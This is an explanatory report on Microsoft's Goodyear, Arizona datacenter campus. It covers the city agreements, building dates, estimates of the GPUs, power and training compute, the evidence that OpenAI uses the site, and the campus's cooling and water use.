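# Microsoft's Goodyear, Arizona datacenter campus and the OpenAI training clusters

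## The site and how it was built

Microsoft's datacenter campus in Goodyear, Arizona, a suburb west of Phoenix, covers about 279 acres beside Phoenix Goodyear Airport. Microsoft bought the land in 2018 for ordinary cloud datacenters, but the campus has since become one of the largest known sites for training AI models. *Microsoft Goodyear*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of AI datacenters, lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips, and Microsoft and "likely" OpenAI as their users. Microsoft has published little about the site, and most of what outsiders know about its construction comes from Goodyear city council files.

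### Some computing terms

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Chipmakers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the same ability suits the arithmetic in large AI models. Nvidia's H100, H200 and GB200 are successive products for this work.

A training run is the computation that produces a model. GPUs work through a huge body of text or other data in batches, and after each batch the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. A large run can take months even on thousands of GPUs. The GPUs have to combine their results at every step, so a slow connection would leave them idle much of the time. A training cluster is a set of GPUs on a network fast enough for them to train one model together.

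Epoch AI estimates that Goodyear has 202 megawatts (MW) of IT power and about 205,000 H100-equivalents. IT power is the electrical power available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and other building loads. H100-equivalents express a mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing rate. In Epoch AI's figures, one H100-equivalent is about 2 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. The measure does not account for memory or networking, so two sites with the same total may differ in how well they can train a model.

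### Three campuses in the West Valley

Microsoft has three datacenter campuses in the suburbs west of Phoenix, and two of them are in Goodyear. The airport campus is PHX 10-11 in city records. The other, PHX 70, is at Citrus and Indian School Roads, about nine miles from the airport campus, according to KTAR News' *Microsoft reportedly buying another chunk of land in Goodyear* (2019). Microsoft paid $37 million for 147 acres there in April 2019. PHX 70 has its own contract with the city, which runs from 2020 to 2040, according to the City of Goodyear's *Development Agreement* (2025) record.

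The third campus is in El Mirage, near Luke Air Force Base. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported in 2024 that Microsoft had opened its first building there in 2021 and had just spent more than $258 million on another 283 acres.

On May 29, 2026, Microsoft closed a purchase of 100 acres in Goodyear for over $130 million, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *Microsoft spends $130M on Goodyear land to expand West Valley data center* (2026). Microsoft had already been leasing the land from the seller, First Industrial Realty Trust. The land adjoins PHX 70, and the purchase did not expand the airport campus. CoStar News' *Microsoft scoops up 100 acres to expand Phoenix data center footprint* (2026) says only that the land is beside Microsoft's development "in Goodyear", which could mean either campus, so the purchase is easy to attribute to the wrong one.

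The Phoenix Business Journal put Microsoft's total spending on West Valley datacenter land at roughly $473 million for about 800 acres. That total covers the four purchases in the article and seems to omit a purchase of about 150 acres in El Mirage, which Data Center Dynamics dates to 2019. The airport site was the cheapest of the four per acre, at about $172,000, compared with $1.3 million for the 2026 purchase.

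### The purchase and the fast track

Sources give the same $48 million price for the airport site but different sale dates and acreages. Rose Law Group Reporter's *Microsoft to start construction on Goodyear facility* dates the sale to August 2018 and lists Carefree Partners Investments as the seller, while KTAR News gives September. The acreage ranges from 259 to 279 in different articles. A staff report in the packet for the City of Goodyear's *City Council Regular Meeting* (2023) and the city's council resolution both give 279. The land lies between Bullard Avenue and Litchfield Road and runs from Broadway Road north to the highway MC-85.

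On December 17, 2018, Goodyear's city council rezoned the site for light industry, allowing metal buildings 60 feet high. The reporter Corina Vanek noted in *Goodyear approves rezoning of Microsoft site* that nobody at the meeting named Microsoft. City officials spoke of "PHX 10-11" and a "technology center", but one councilman said the council had discussed the parcel in several closed sessions.

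Several smaller approvals followed in January and February 2019, according to a list City of Goodyear staff later made. The council annexed a stretch of Broadway Road so that Microsoft could improve it, and made it possible to merge the land into lots that suited the company's plans. It authorized an "at-risk" grading permit, which lets a developer start moving earth before the final approvals but leaves it to bear the loss if the plans change. It also set up a self-certification process for the project, in which a developer's own professionals typically vouch that plans meet the code, shortening the city's review.

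The largest concession came on February 25. Goodyear normally issues building permits only after it has approved a site plan and a final plat, the map that fixes lot lines and easements. Microsoft had neither. According to the proposed agreement, quoted in Vanek's *Goodyear set to vote on expedited Microsoft development*, Microsoft wanted to start its first two buildings before the site plan, an engineering study of the utilities by the firm Carollo, and the city's decision on what pipes and other utility works the site would need. The council approved the agreement unanimously and with little discussion of the plans, according to Vanek's *Goodyear gives OK to expedited Microsoft development*. These articles survive partly as excerpts on the website of Rose Law Group, the firm that represented Microsoft, but later city records support the main terms.

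Residents still did not know what Microsoft was building. ABC15's *Goodyear City Council adopts resolution approving development agreement for Microsoft* reported that work was already starting along Broadway Road and that locals hoped for a major employer with high-paying jobs. The agreement did not specify a number of jobs. Some months later the city released a site plan, and a Microsoft spokesman confirmed to the Arizona Republic that the land was for datacenters to meet demand for "cloud and internet services", as Bowling reported in *Microsoft sites in metro Phoenix will be data centers*.

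### What each side took on

The lasting contract is the Infrastructure Development Agreement, which the parties recorded in June 2019. According to the City of Goodyear's *Development Agreement* (2025) entry, Microsoft could begin building before the city had worked out the water, wastewater and industrial discharge systems for the finished campus. In return, Microsoft would build all of those systems, on and off the site, or have others build them. Microsoft also had to pay for the engineering studies and to acquire and hand over any land needed for the public works, according to the City of Goodyear staff report.

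Microsoft mainly gained time. The city got construction sales tax, development fees and utilities at the developer's expense, but it accepted the risk that buildings would be ready before the pipes that served them. By March 2023, the second building, PHX 11, was almost complete, but Microsoft had not finished the wastewater works that the city required before occupancy. The council agreed to a third amendment, which set new wastewater terms and required Microsoft to deposit $800,000 for a representative whom the city would retain to coordinate work at both Goodyear campuses. City staff were guarded about the long-term finances, writing that the cost of added municipal services "may or may not be offset" by tax revenue.

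The agreement runs to the end of 2030. In February 2025 the City of Goodyear marked it 50% complete and "at risk with corrective actions", without giving a reason. The rating was the same when staff last modified the entry in June 2026.

Microsoft's land surrounds a city booster station, which stores drinking water in a 750,000-gallon tank and pumps it into the mains. Microsoft wanted the station's site, and in June 2023 a fourth amendment to its agreement with the city allowed it to buy the station if it paid for a replacement elsewhere. The two sides then realized that the old station could not close before the new one opened, because Microsoft's existing buildings rely on it for fire flow, the supply of water that firefighters need.

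The Fifth Amendment, in the City of Goodyear's *Resolution No. 2024-2417* (2024), changed the order of events. Microsoft puts $3,545,459 in escrow, and the city draws on it to design and build a new station within five years. Microsoft had already bought a 7,339-square-foot corner of the old site for $85,960. Once the new station is running, it pays $173,454 for the rest and removes the structures there. The council approved the amendment on July 8, 2024, according to Govly's *City Council Regular Meeting* (2024), an automated summary.

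Microsoft's share of the cost is capped at the escrow sum, and the city pays anything above it, including the price of the larger tank it wants. Most of that sum is based on an estimate that Brown and Caldwell, an engineering firm working for Microsoft, made when the design was at most 2% complete. The firm estimated that construction would cost between about $1.6 million and $6.3 million. At the top of that range, the city would have to pay roughly $3 million, even without a larger tank.

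### When the buildings opened

Microsoft originally planned to build five datacenters in phases. Brown and Caldwell prepared its 2024 estimate for a building called PHX 15, which would be the sixth if Microsoft numbers its buildings in order from PHX 10.

Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images and uses its own numbers for the buildings. By its account, crews were clearing land for Building 1 in June 2021, and the building was operating by April 2023. Building 2 followed in January 2025, and Buildings 3 and 4 in September 2025. By late April 2026, foundations for Buildings 5 and 6 appeared to be underway just north of Building 4. The operating dates are interpolated between images, so they could be off by some months.

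Other sources put some openings earlier. Cleanview, a commercial project tracker, dates PHX 10 to 2020 and PHX 11 to 2023. *Microsoft PHX10*, from the tracker Baxtel, dates PHX 10 to 2022. Data Center Dynamics counted two datacenters at the airport site in 2024, but by Epoch AI's account only one was operating then.

City records cast doubt on April 2023 as the opening date of the first building. A July 2020 amendment already dealt with occupancy certificates for PHX 10. Another amendment dealt with PHX 11 in April 2021, two months before Epoch AI's date for the start of land clearing for Building 1. In early March 2023, City of Goodyear staff described PHX 10 as already using Microsoft's water right.

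The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI's Building 1 is PHX 11. Epoch AI's directory covers AI datacenters, so it may have left out PHX 10 as an ordinary cloud building. If its numbering starts at PHX 11, its dates fit the city's account of that building and Cleanview's years. This is an inference, because Epoch AI does not use Microsoft's building numbers. The table shows both readings.

| Building | Floor area in square feet | Status in March 2023, from the City of Goodyear | Opening year in Cleanview | Epoch AI date if Building 1 is PHX 10 | Epoch AI date if Building 1 is PHX 11 |
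|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHX 10 | 244,666 in Cleanview; 290,000 in the press | In use | 2020 | April 2023 | Not in the count |
| PHX 11 | 242,678 in Cleanview; 250,000 in the press | Almost complete | 2023 | January 2025 | April 2023 |
| PHX 12 | 250,000 planned, in the press | Microsoft seeking a building permit | No date | September 2025 | January 2025 |
| PHX 13 | 245,000 in Cleanview | Future phase | 2025 | September 2025 | September 2025 |
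| PHX 14 (number inferred) | No figure | Future phase | No date | Foundations, April 2026 | September 2025 |
| PHX 15 | 245,000 planned, in Cleanview | Not in the original plan | 2027 expected | Foundations, April 2026 | Foundations, April 2026 |

The press figures for floor area come from the Phoenix Business Journal's *Microsoft agrees to make data centers air cooled amid water infrastructure challenges*, a report on the March 2023 council meeting. If Epoch AI did skip PHX 10, the campus had five finished buildings by late 2025 with two more on the way, and Epoch AI's totals for power and computing omit one building. Epoch AI's July 2026 update gives 202 MW for both current and projected IT power, so its projection does not yet include the new foundations.

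Microsoft's West US 3 region, a group of Azure cloud datacenters, opened in June 2021. That date doesn't establish the age of the Goodyear campus, because the region covers the Phoenix area, where Microsoft also opened its first El Mirage building that year.

### Costs, jobs and electricity

Cameron Carter, an attorney for Microsoft, told the council in March 2023 that each building was an investment of more than $300 million, the Phoenix Business Journal reported. That figure probably covers construction without the computers, because Epoch AI estimates that a single building with its chips costs $1.5 billion.

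Microsoft publishes job numbers only for the whole Phoenix area. Microsoft (2024) counted 174 people at its datacenters there in April 2024 and projected 763 employees and contractors by the end of 2026. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) put the number at about 430 for El Mirage and Goodyear and expected more than 2,050 construction jobs at the peak. It also said that one building usually has around 50 staff, working in shifts. At that rate, four or five buildings by the airport would employ 200 to 250 people, fewer than was hoped in 2019.

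Microsoft has a contract to buy power from Sun Streams 2, a 150 MW solar plant in Arizona. When it announced the deal, the company expected the plant to cover the energy load of each new campus, according to Area Development's *Microsoft Plans Data Centers in El Mirage and Goodyear, Arizona* (2019). The campuses now need more power than the plant can supply. Epoch AI estimates 202 MW for the computers at the airport site alone, which is more than the plant produces even in full sun. The plant produces nothing at night, so the campus must also draw on other generation through the grid. Cleanview lists 57 MW for PHX 70 and for each of the four airport buildings it covers, which looks more like a standard assumption than a measurement of any one building.

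## The computing clusters and the models trained on them

Microsoft has not published a count of the GPUs at the Goodyear campus, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has named an OpenAI model trained there. Outside estimates of the hardware agree fairly well. There is less evidence about who has used the hardware, and most of it traces back to one research firm and one anonymous source.

### Estimating the hardware

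Epoch AI estimates a datacenter's IT power mainly from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits what can run inside. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers count the cooling units and their fans in satellite images. They estimate cooling capacity from those counts using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. To get IT power, they allow for the capacity used to remove heat from lighting and power supplies.

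Epoch AI then guesses which chip the building uses, usually from what the owner was buying about three months before it opened. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200, the processor inside GB200 systems. (A GB200 module contains two B200s, but most sources count the processors singly and call each one a GB200.) Epoch AI then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, to get the number of chips.

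Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that an H100 uses 700 watts, the rest of its server uses about 575 watts per GPU, and storage and networking add about another 10%. That comes to 1.4 kilowatts per H100, so a 40 MW building could power roughly 28,500 of them. Epoch AI's figure for Building 1 is 29,000.

Epoch AI estimates that the campus cost $7.7 billion by multiplying its IT power by a flat $38 billion per gigawatt, so the figure adds no new evidence about the site. The rate includes $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, construction and utility works. At $12 billion per gigawatt, a 40 MW building would cost about $480 million before servers and networks, which is compatible with the "more than $300 million" that Microsoft's attorney gave the city council.

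The other main estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells building-by-building data on datacenters. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, estimated that Microsoft's Arizona cluster had about 130,000 GPUs in four buildings. The table compares their account with Epoch AI's, matching buildings by order of completion.

| Epoch AI's building | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost with chips | Chips and year in Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
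|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 MW | 29,000 | $1.5 billion | H100, 2023 |
| 2 | 41 MW | 29,000 | $1.6 billion | H200, 2024 |
| 3 and 4 | 121 MW | 147,000 | $4.6 billion | GB200, 2025 |
| Total | 202 MW | 205,000 | $7.7 billion | About 130,000 GPUs |

The totals of 205,000 and 130,000 look far apart because they are in different units. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at the same rate, so Epoch AI's figure for the first two buildings equals about 58,000 actual chips. The GB200 is faster. *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), an essay by Mustafa Suleyman, an executive of Microsoft's model-building division, gives speeds that make a B200 worth 2.3 H100s. The division's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), uses a slightly higher speed for the GB200 version, which makes it worth 2.5. At those rates, 147,000 H100-equivalents are 58,000 to 65,000 chips, and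 the whole campus has 116,000 to 123,000.

An estimate based on power gives a similar answer. Suleyman says a rack of 72 of the newer GPUs draws 120 kilowatts. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for other equipment brings this to about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, so 121 MW would power about 64,000 GPUs.

The two estimates differ by around a tenth, which is well within the method's margin of error. Epoch AI expects only 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a range of about 145 to 280 MW for Goodyear. The older buildings are probably harder to judge, because they use outside air for cooling and have less equipment visible in satellite images. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Epoch AI lists a SemiAnalysis article among its three sources for the site.

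The campus probably passed 100,000 GPUs in 2025, later than a claim that circulated online in 2024. According to that claim, three buildings of 48 MW each held 100,000 H100s and were running by about May 2024. Three such buildings could power roughly that many, but too few were operating by then. Epoch AI counts only one building operating in mid-2024, with 29,000 H100-equivalents. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that a second was filling with H200s that year, but they date the third and fourth, with GB200s, to 2025. Even if PHX 10, which Epoch AI may not have counted, was also full of H100s, two 48 MW buildings could power only about 69,000.

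### The evidence that OpenAI uses the site

An anonymous source told The Atlantic that the Goodyear datacenters were for OpenAI's use. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment. The source's account is the only one that appears to come from someone with direct knowledge.

The most specific account comes from SemiAnalysis, where Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe Arizona as the second major training cluster that Microsoft built for OpenAI, after one in Iowa. They don't name the city, and the state alone isn't enough to identify the campus, because the same article mentions that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, trains video models in Arizona on another cloud provider's machines. An earlier SemiAnalysis article helps narrow down the location. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) wrote that Microsoft's largest training cluster was in the Arizona desert,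 and that its water use had forced the company to switch to air-cooled chillers for later buildings on that campus. Microsoft agreed to such a switch with Goodyear's council in March 2023, for the campus by the airport.

Epoch AI's "likely" judgement about OpenAI probably depends on the SemiAnalysis article, so it adds less independent evidence than it seems to. Its other listed sources for the site are a county map and a dust control permit, neither of which would normally identify a cloud customer.

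Microsoft executives have talked about OpenAI's machines without saying where they are. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Glenn Lockwood (2026) describes a former job at Microsoft working on the architecture of very large training clusters, and Lockwood's online notes collect what the company has disclosed. At Microsoft's Build conference in May 2024, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, compared the system that trained GPT-3 to a shark and the one that trained GPT-4 to an orca. Scott said Microsoft had "just deployed" a third system about as big as a whale. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, said Microsoft was building out a system to train OpenAI's next models and had already run a benchmark in November 2023 on part of it, which had 14,400 H100s.

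The timing is consistent with Goodyear, since an H100 system for OpenAI was coming online in 2023, the year in which SemiAnalysis dates the first H100 building in Arizona. If Microsoft's largest training cluster in September 2024 was at Goodyear, the "whale" probably was too. But Russinovich also said that Microsoft had been adding the equivalent of five such slices every month. At that rate, Microsoft would have added about 430,000 H100s across the company in the six months to May 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 29,000 at Goodyear at the time. Microsoft could therefore have put the whale at another site or spread it over several.

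GPT-4 did not come from Goodyear. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that a Microsoft executive had said in a speech that the model was made in Iowa. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that the Iowa cluster had about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, and that OpenAI used only two halls of one building, with around 19 MW. They say GPT-3.5 was trained there. Goodyear now has about ten times as much power. In October 2026 a seller listed 19,200 A100s on eBay, in servers with a network card specific to Azure. Lockwood thinks they may have come from Iowa, so the cluster there may already be gone.

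GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a better candidate, and online commentators have suggested that it was trained at Goodyear. According to Lockwood's notes on the technique, OpenAI has confirmed that it trained the model across more than one cluster. In this kind of training, each cluster typically keeps its own copy of the model and works through different data, and the clusters then combine their calculated adjustments. This suits slower long-distance links because less data has to pass between sites than within one. Lockwood also quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same stack as GPT-4. None of this identifies the clusters OpenAI used. If SemiAnalysis is right, Goodyear was one of the larger sites available to OpenAI at the time, but there is no stronger evidence linking it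 to GPT-4.5 or any other named OpenAI model.

### What the campus could have trained

The hardware estimates do put a rough ceiling on what a training run at Goodyear could have been. The amount of computation in a run is the number of GPUs, multiplied by each one's peak speed, the share of that peak that does useful work, and the length of the run in seconds. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Patel and Nishball reported that AI companies were reaching about 40% of it on very large models. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so for the first two buildings:

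58,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations

According to estimates from the same source, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations, on about 20,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days. The table shows the same calculation for other parts of the campus.

| Hardware in use | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | 29,000 | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 4 |
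| Buildings 1 and 2 | 58,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 8 |
| Buildings 3 and 4 | 147,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 21 |
| All four | 205,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 29 |

These figures describe possible training runs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether any took place. The last row, a run on all four buildings, is the least realistic. GPUs combine their results at every step, so one slow chip holds up the rest. In an example from Patel and colleagues, a single chip that is 10% slower slows the whole run by 10%. A run on all four buildings would have to divide the work unevenly between H100s and GB200s to keep the faster chips busy. Using only the two GB200 buildings would avoid this problem and still provide about 20 times GPT-4's training computation.

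Linking two buildings is easier. Patel and Nishball describe the usual arrangement as "islands" of GPUs, with fast connections inside each island and slower, longer-range ones between them. When they wrote in June 2024, no single datacenter building had the 150 MW that 100,000 H100s need, so a cluster of that size had to be spread across the buildings of a campus.

The totals in the table also depend on the number format. H100s process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but Patel and Nishball put the best utilisation with 8-bit numbers at 35%, below the 40% assumed here. Together, these figures would raise every total by three quarters. The totals could also be too high, because the one large run that Microsoft has described in detail reached only about half the assumed utilisation.

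### Microsoft's own model

That run produced the base of MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from Microsoft AI. The base model has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 35 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. Microsoft AI trained it on 30 trillion tokens with "8K" GB200s (8,192, according to Lockwood). That is about 6% of the 130,000 GPUs that SemiAnalysis attributes to the Arizona cluster. At 1.9 kilowatts each, the 8,192 GPUs would need around 16 MW, roughly a quarter of the power of one of the newer buildings.

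The main part of the training took about three weeks. Lockwood calculates from Microsoft AI's figures that it lasted 510 hours, of which 459 were productive. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from periods when the cluster ran below its normal speed. The GPUs also spent 14 hours not training at all and 6.5 hours redoing work after failures. Lockwood gives the throughput as 2.2 million tokens per GPU per second, but the correct figure is about 2,200 (30 trillion tokens over 459 hours on 8,192 GPUs).

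The run took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming the usual six operations per active parameter per token. This is less than a third of the estimate for GPT-4, so training the only large model that Microsoft has publicly linked to its Phoenix-area datacenters required a small fraction of the computing that the Goodyear campus could provide. Microsoft AI then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The largest such job used 4,096 GPUs to generate attempts and 768 to update the model, according to Lockwood.

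Epoch AI writes that Microsoft "indicated" in May 2026 that it had trained MAI-Thinking-1 at Goodyear. Microsoft AI's technical report, from June, describes the location less exactly. It says that the main run used a single cluster at one site and that the model was "primarily trained on Microsoft-owned infrastructure in Phoenix, AZ". The report mentions Goodyear only as the city where Microsoft is helping to pay for a water storage facility. "Phoenix" could mean any of Microsoft's three West Valley campuses.

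Suleyman's essay does not settle the question. It includes a photograph captioned "A Microsoft data center in Arizona", which Lockwood says appears to show the Goodyear complex. Lockwood also reads the essay as implying that Microsoft AI uses a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that may be in Arizona. But Suleyman writes that clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs "are now normal" without saying whose they are or what ran in the pictured building.

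The airport campus in Goodyear is the most likely site for the run, mainly because of its hardware. The run needed thousands of GB200s in a Microsoft-owned datacenter near Phoenix, and analysts place two buildings full of GB200s at the campus from 2025. However, a GB200 cluster at El Mirage or PHX 70 would fit Microsoft's wording just as well, and Lockwood says only that the run was "probably" on Microsoft AI's Arizona supercomputer. An earlier model, MAI-1, was trained on about 15,000 H100s, which would fit in half of one Goodyear building, but Lockwood's notes do not give a training location.

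### The move to larger sites

By the time the GB200 buildings opened, Microsoft and OpenAI were already building larger sites using Microsoft's next design, Fairwater. Each Fairwater has a GPU building of about 300 MW with room for more than 150,000 GB200s, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. One such building can therefore hold more GPUs than the whole Goodyear campus, where nearly all the GPUs in the first two buildings are older chips. Ontiveros and colleagues describe the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, as fully dedicated to OpenAI, and say a sister site near Atlanta was also built for OpenAI. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* describes Fairwater as a single cluster in which hundreds of thousands of processors can train one model.

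OpenAI also went to other suppliers. In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer called Stargate, which Microsoft would pay for and which could cost more than $115 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly planning $100 billion datacenter project*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Microsoft meant to build it in Wisconsin. The first Stargate contract went instead to Oracle, for a site in Abilene, Texas, where construction began in May 2024 and operations in September 2025. Ontiveros and colleagues attribute the loss to Microsoft's slow building, but they also think Microsoft partly chose to let the business go, because OpenAI would have eventually provided nearly half of Azure's revenue at lower margins than its other customers.

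Goodyear is now small compared with Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta. Epoch AI puts Abilene at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, five times its figure for Goodyear, and Atlanta at 769,000, nearly four times. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Atlanta could already do 23 such runs in a month. Under the assumptions in the table above, Goodyear could do about ten.

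A company with access to those sites has less reason to train its largest models at Goodyear, though the campus would still suit smaller runs, experiments, or serving finished models to users. In November 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that Azure's capacity for large clusters seemed to go straight to OpenAI. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed OpenAI as a likely user of Goodyear, alongside Microsoft. If Microsoft AI trained its model there, the run used about 6% of the GPUs for three weeks. Neither company has said how they divide the rest, and Epoch AI notes that such arrangements are often secret.

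## How the buildings are cooled and how much water that takes

The older buildings at the Goodyear campus cool their computers with outside air, and on hot days they evaporate water to chill that air. Under a 2023 agreement with the city, later buildings must use cooling systems that don't evaporate water. Microsoft publishes its water use only for the whole Phoenix area, so estimates for the campus depend on assumptions about how heavily the computers are used and how much water the campus uses per unit of energy.

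### Three ways to remove heat

In direct evaporative cooling, fans draw in outside air, push it past the servers and blow it out hot. Below 85°F (29.4°C), outside air is cool enough without water. Above that temperature, the air first passes through a "water-saturated medium" (Microsoft, *Modern datacenter cooling*, 2023), where some of the water evaporates and takes heat from the air. This works well in dry desert air, but the air starts so hot that cooling it takes a lot of water. According to *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* (Priest and Solomon, 2026), Microsoft's datacenters need water for up to 40% of the year in Phoenix, compared with about 10% in Virginia.

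The buildings recirculate the water that does not evaporate, two to five times in Arizona, according to Microsoft. Evaporation leaves salts behind, so the remaining water gets saltier until the building sends it to the sewer and takes in fresh water. Goodyear's supply is already high in dissolved solids, and the first three buildings recirculate their water only twice, the Phoenix Business Journal reported. In engineering, two cycles usually means that the salts reach twice their original concentration. If that is the meaning here, half the water evaporates and half goes to the sewer. With five cycles, a fifth would go to the sewer.

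An air-cooled chiller works like a home air conditioner. Coolant in a sealed loop carries heat out of the building to the chiller, where a compressor and a refrigerant move that heat into the outside air. No water evaporates, but the compressor uses much more electricity than fans alone.

Chip-level cooling sends liquid through plates attached to the processors. Liquid removes heat better than air, and Nvidia's GB200 racks need it because they pack 72 GPUs so tightly. The liquid carries the heat out of the server, and other equipment then releases it outdoors. Google's liquid-cooled campuses do this with cooling towers that evaporate water, as Patel and colleagues describe. Microsoft's zero-evaporation design uses chillers instead, so the same liquid can circulate for years.

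### Microsoft's efficiency figures

The industry measures cooling with two ratios. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a datacenter uses in a year for cooling and humidification, divided by the kilowatt-hours its computers use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy the datacenter uses, divided by the energy its computers use. Lower is better for both, and a PUE of 1 would mean all the energy reached the computers.

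Microsoft's *Arizona, USA* gives a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 2.24 litres per kilowatt-hour and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.223 for 2022. The company's global average WUE in 2021 was 0.49 litres per kilowatt-hour. Patel and colleagues apply the 2022 Arizona figures to Microsoft's largest training cluster, but those figures cover all of the company's Phoenix datacenters in the year before the building Epoch AI calls Building 1 opened. The figures mostly describe ordinary cloud servers in a region that had opened only in mid-2021. Microsoft expects both ratios to improve as datacenters fill up, so partly empty buildings may have made the 2022 figures worse.

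PUE also makes air-cooled buildings look more efficient than they are, because the fans inside servers count as computing equipment. Patel and colleagues estimate that these fans take at least 15% of the power of an air-cooled H100 server, compared with under 5% in a liquid-cooled one. At 15%, dividing the PUE of 1.223 by the remaining 85% gives 1.44, so each watt of useful work needs another 0.44 watts for fans, cooling and other loads.

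Water use per kilowatt-hour has since fallen. An undated Microsoft table lists a WUE of 1.63 and a PUE of 1.18 for Arizona. Priest and Solomon report that the Phoenix datacenters improved their WUE by 23% in the year to June 2025, after Microsoft adjusted temperature and humidity settings and stopped overcooling.

Microsoft (2026) then published electricity and water totals by location. Miller (2026), in *Microsoft Shares Data Center Campus Power and Water Usage*, could not remember an earlier disclosure of power use at that level. The Phoenix entry combines all the datacenters Microsoft owns and runs in the area, although Miller calls the data campus-level. In the year to June 2025, these datacenters used 954,206 megawatt-hours of electricity and withdrew 981 million litres of water. That is 1.03 litres per kilowatt-hour of total electricity, or about 1.2 per kilowatt-hour of computing if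 the PUE was still 1.18. If the WUE of 1.63 was for the previous year, a 23% improvement would bring it to 1.26, which is close to that figure.

Among Microsoft's locations, only Quincy, Washington, withdrew more water than Phoenix, and about three quarters of Quincy's was recycled or otherwise non-potable. Microsoft lists no such source for Phoenix. Its datacenters in Boydton, Virginia, used more than three times as much electricity as those in Phoenix but little more than a third as much water. Microsoft says it restored 2,675 million litres to watersheds in the Phoenix area through outside projects, but that doesn't reduce the amount its buildings take from the mains.

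### The published volumes

Microsoft's original design called for direct evaporative cooling in all five planned buildings. The Phoenix Business Journal reported that this would have required 1 million gallons a day "or a maximum of 5 million" for the site. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft swapping water for air cooling at campus in Phoenix, Arizona*, which cites city documents, gives 1 million gallons as the limit for each building. The per-building figure is more likely, because five buildings at 1 million gallons each would add up to the 5 million maximum.

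The most quoted annual figure comes from The Atlantic. According to Futurism's account of that article, estimates commissioned by Microsoft put the campus's use at 56 million gallons of drinking water a year once it had three buildings, roughly as much as 670 Goodyear families use. Microsoft's *Sustainable by design* (2024) claims that the zero-evaporation design saves more than 125 million litres of water a year per datacenter.

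| Volume | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 million gallons a day, maximum 5 million | Peak deliveries in the original design, probably per building and for all five |
| 56 million gallons (212 million litres) a year | Estimated drinking water for three buildings |
| More than 33 million gallons (125 million litres) a year | Average saving from one zero-evaporation datacenter, based on Microsoft's global WUE |
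| 259 million gallons (981 million litres) in the year to June 2025 | Withdrawals by all Microsoft-owned datacenters in the Phoenix area |

The figure of 5 million gallons a day is useful for sizing pipes but much less useful for estimating annual use. Over a full year, that rate would total 1.8 billion gallons, seven times what all of Microsoft's Phoenix datacenters withdrew.

The claimed saving is too low for Arizona. Microsoft based it on a global average of 0.30 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, and at that rate the saving corresponds to a datacenter with an average computing load of about 48 MW. At Phoenix's recent rate of 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, an evaporatively cooled datacenter with that load would use about 500 million litres a year.

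### Checking the 56 million gallons

At full load all year and the 2022 WUE, the estimated 40 MW of computers in Building 1 would use:

40,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 2.24 L/kWh ≈ 785 million litres, or 207 million gallons

One building would then use almost four times the water estimated for three buildings. The table gives the results of the same calculation with the newer rates, along with the average load that 56 million gallons could support.

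| WUE in L/kWh | Period | Annual water for 40 MW at full load | Load that 56 million gallons would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 2022 | 207 million gallons | 11 MW |
| 1.63 | Not stated | 151 million gallons | 15 MW |
| 1.2 (calculated) | Year to June 2025 | 111 million gallons | 20 MW |

The improvement in WUE explains only part of the gap. Even at a WUE of 1.2 liters per kWh, three 40 MW buildings at full load would need about 333 million gallons a year, six times the estimate.

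The estimate may also count only the water that evaporates. Futurism writes that the campus would "consume" 56 million gallons. In water accounting, consumed water is water that does not return to the sewer. Microsoft calculates its WUE from withdrawals, at least in its 2024 post. If half the water goes to the sewer, the campus would need 112 million gallons delivered to evaporate 56 million. At the recent rate, that would support an average load of 40 MW across the three buildings, a third of their capacity.

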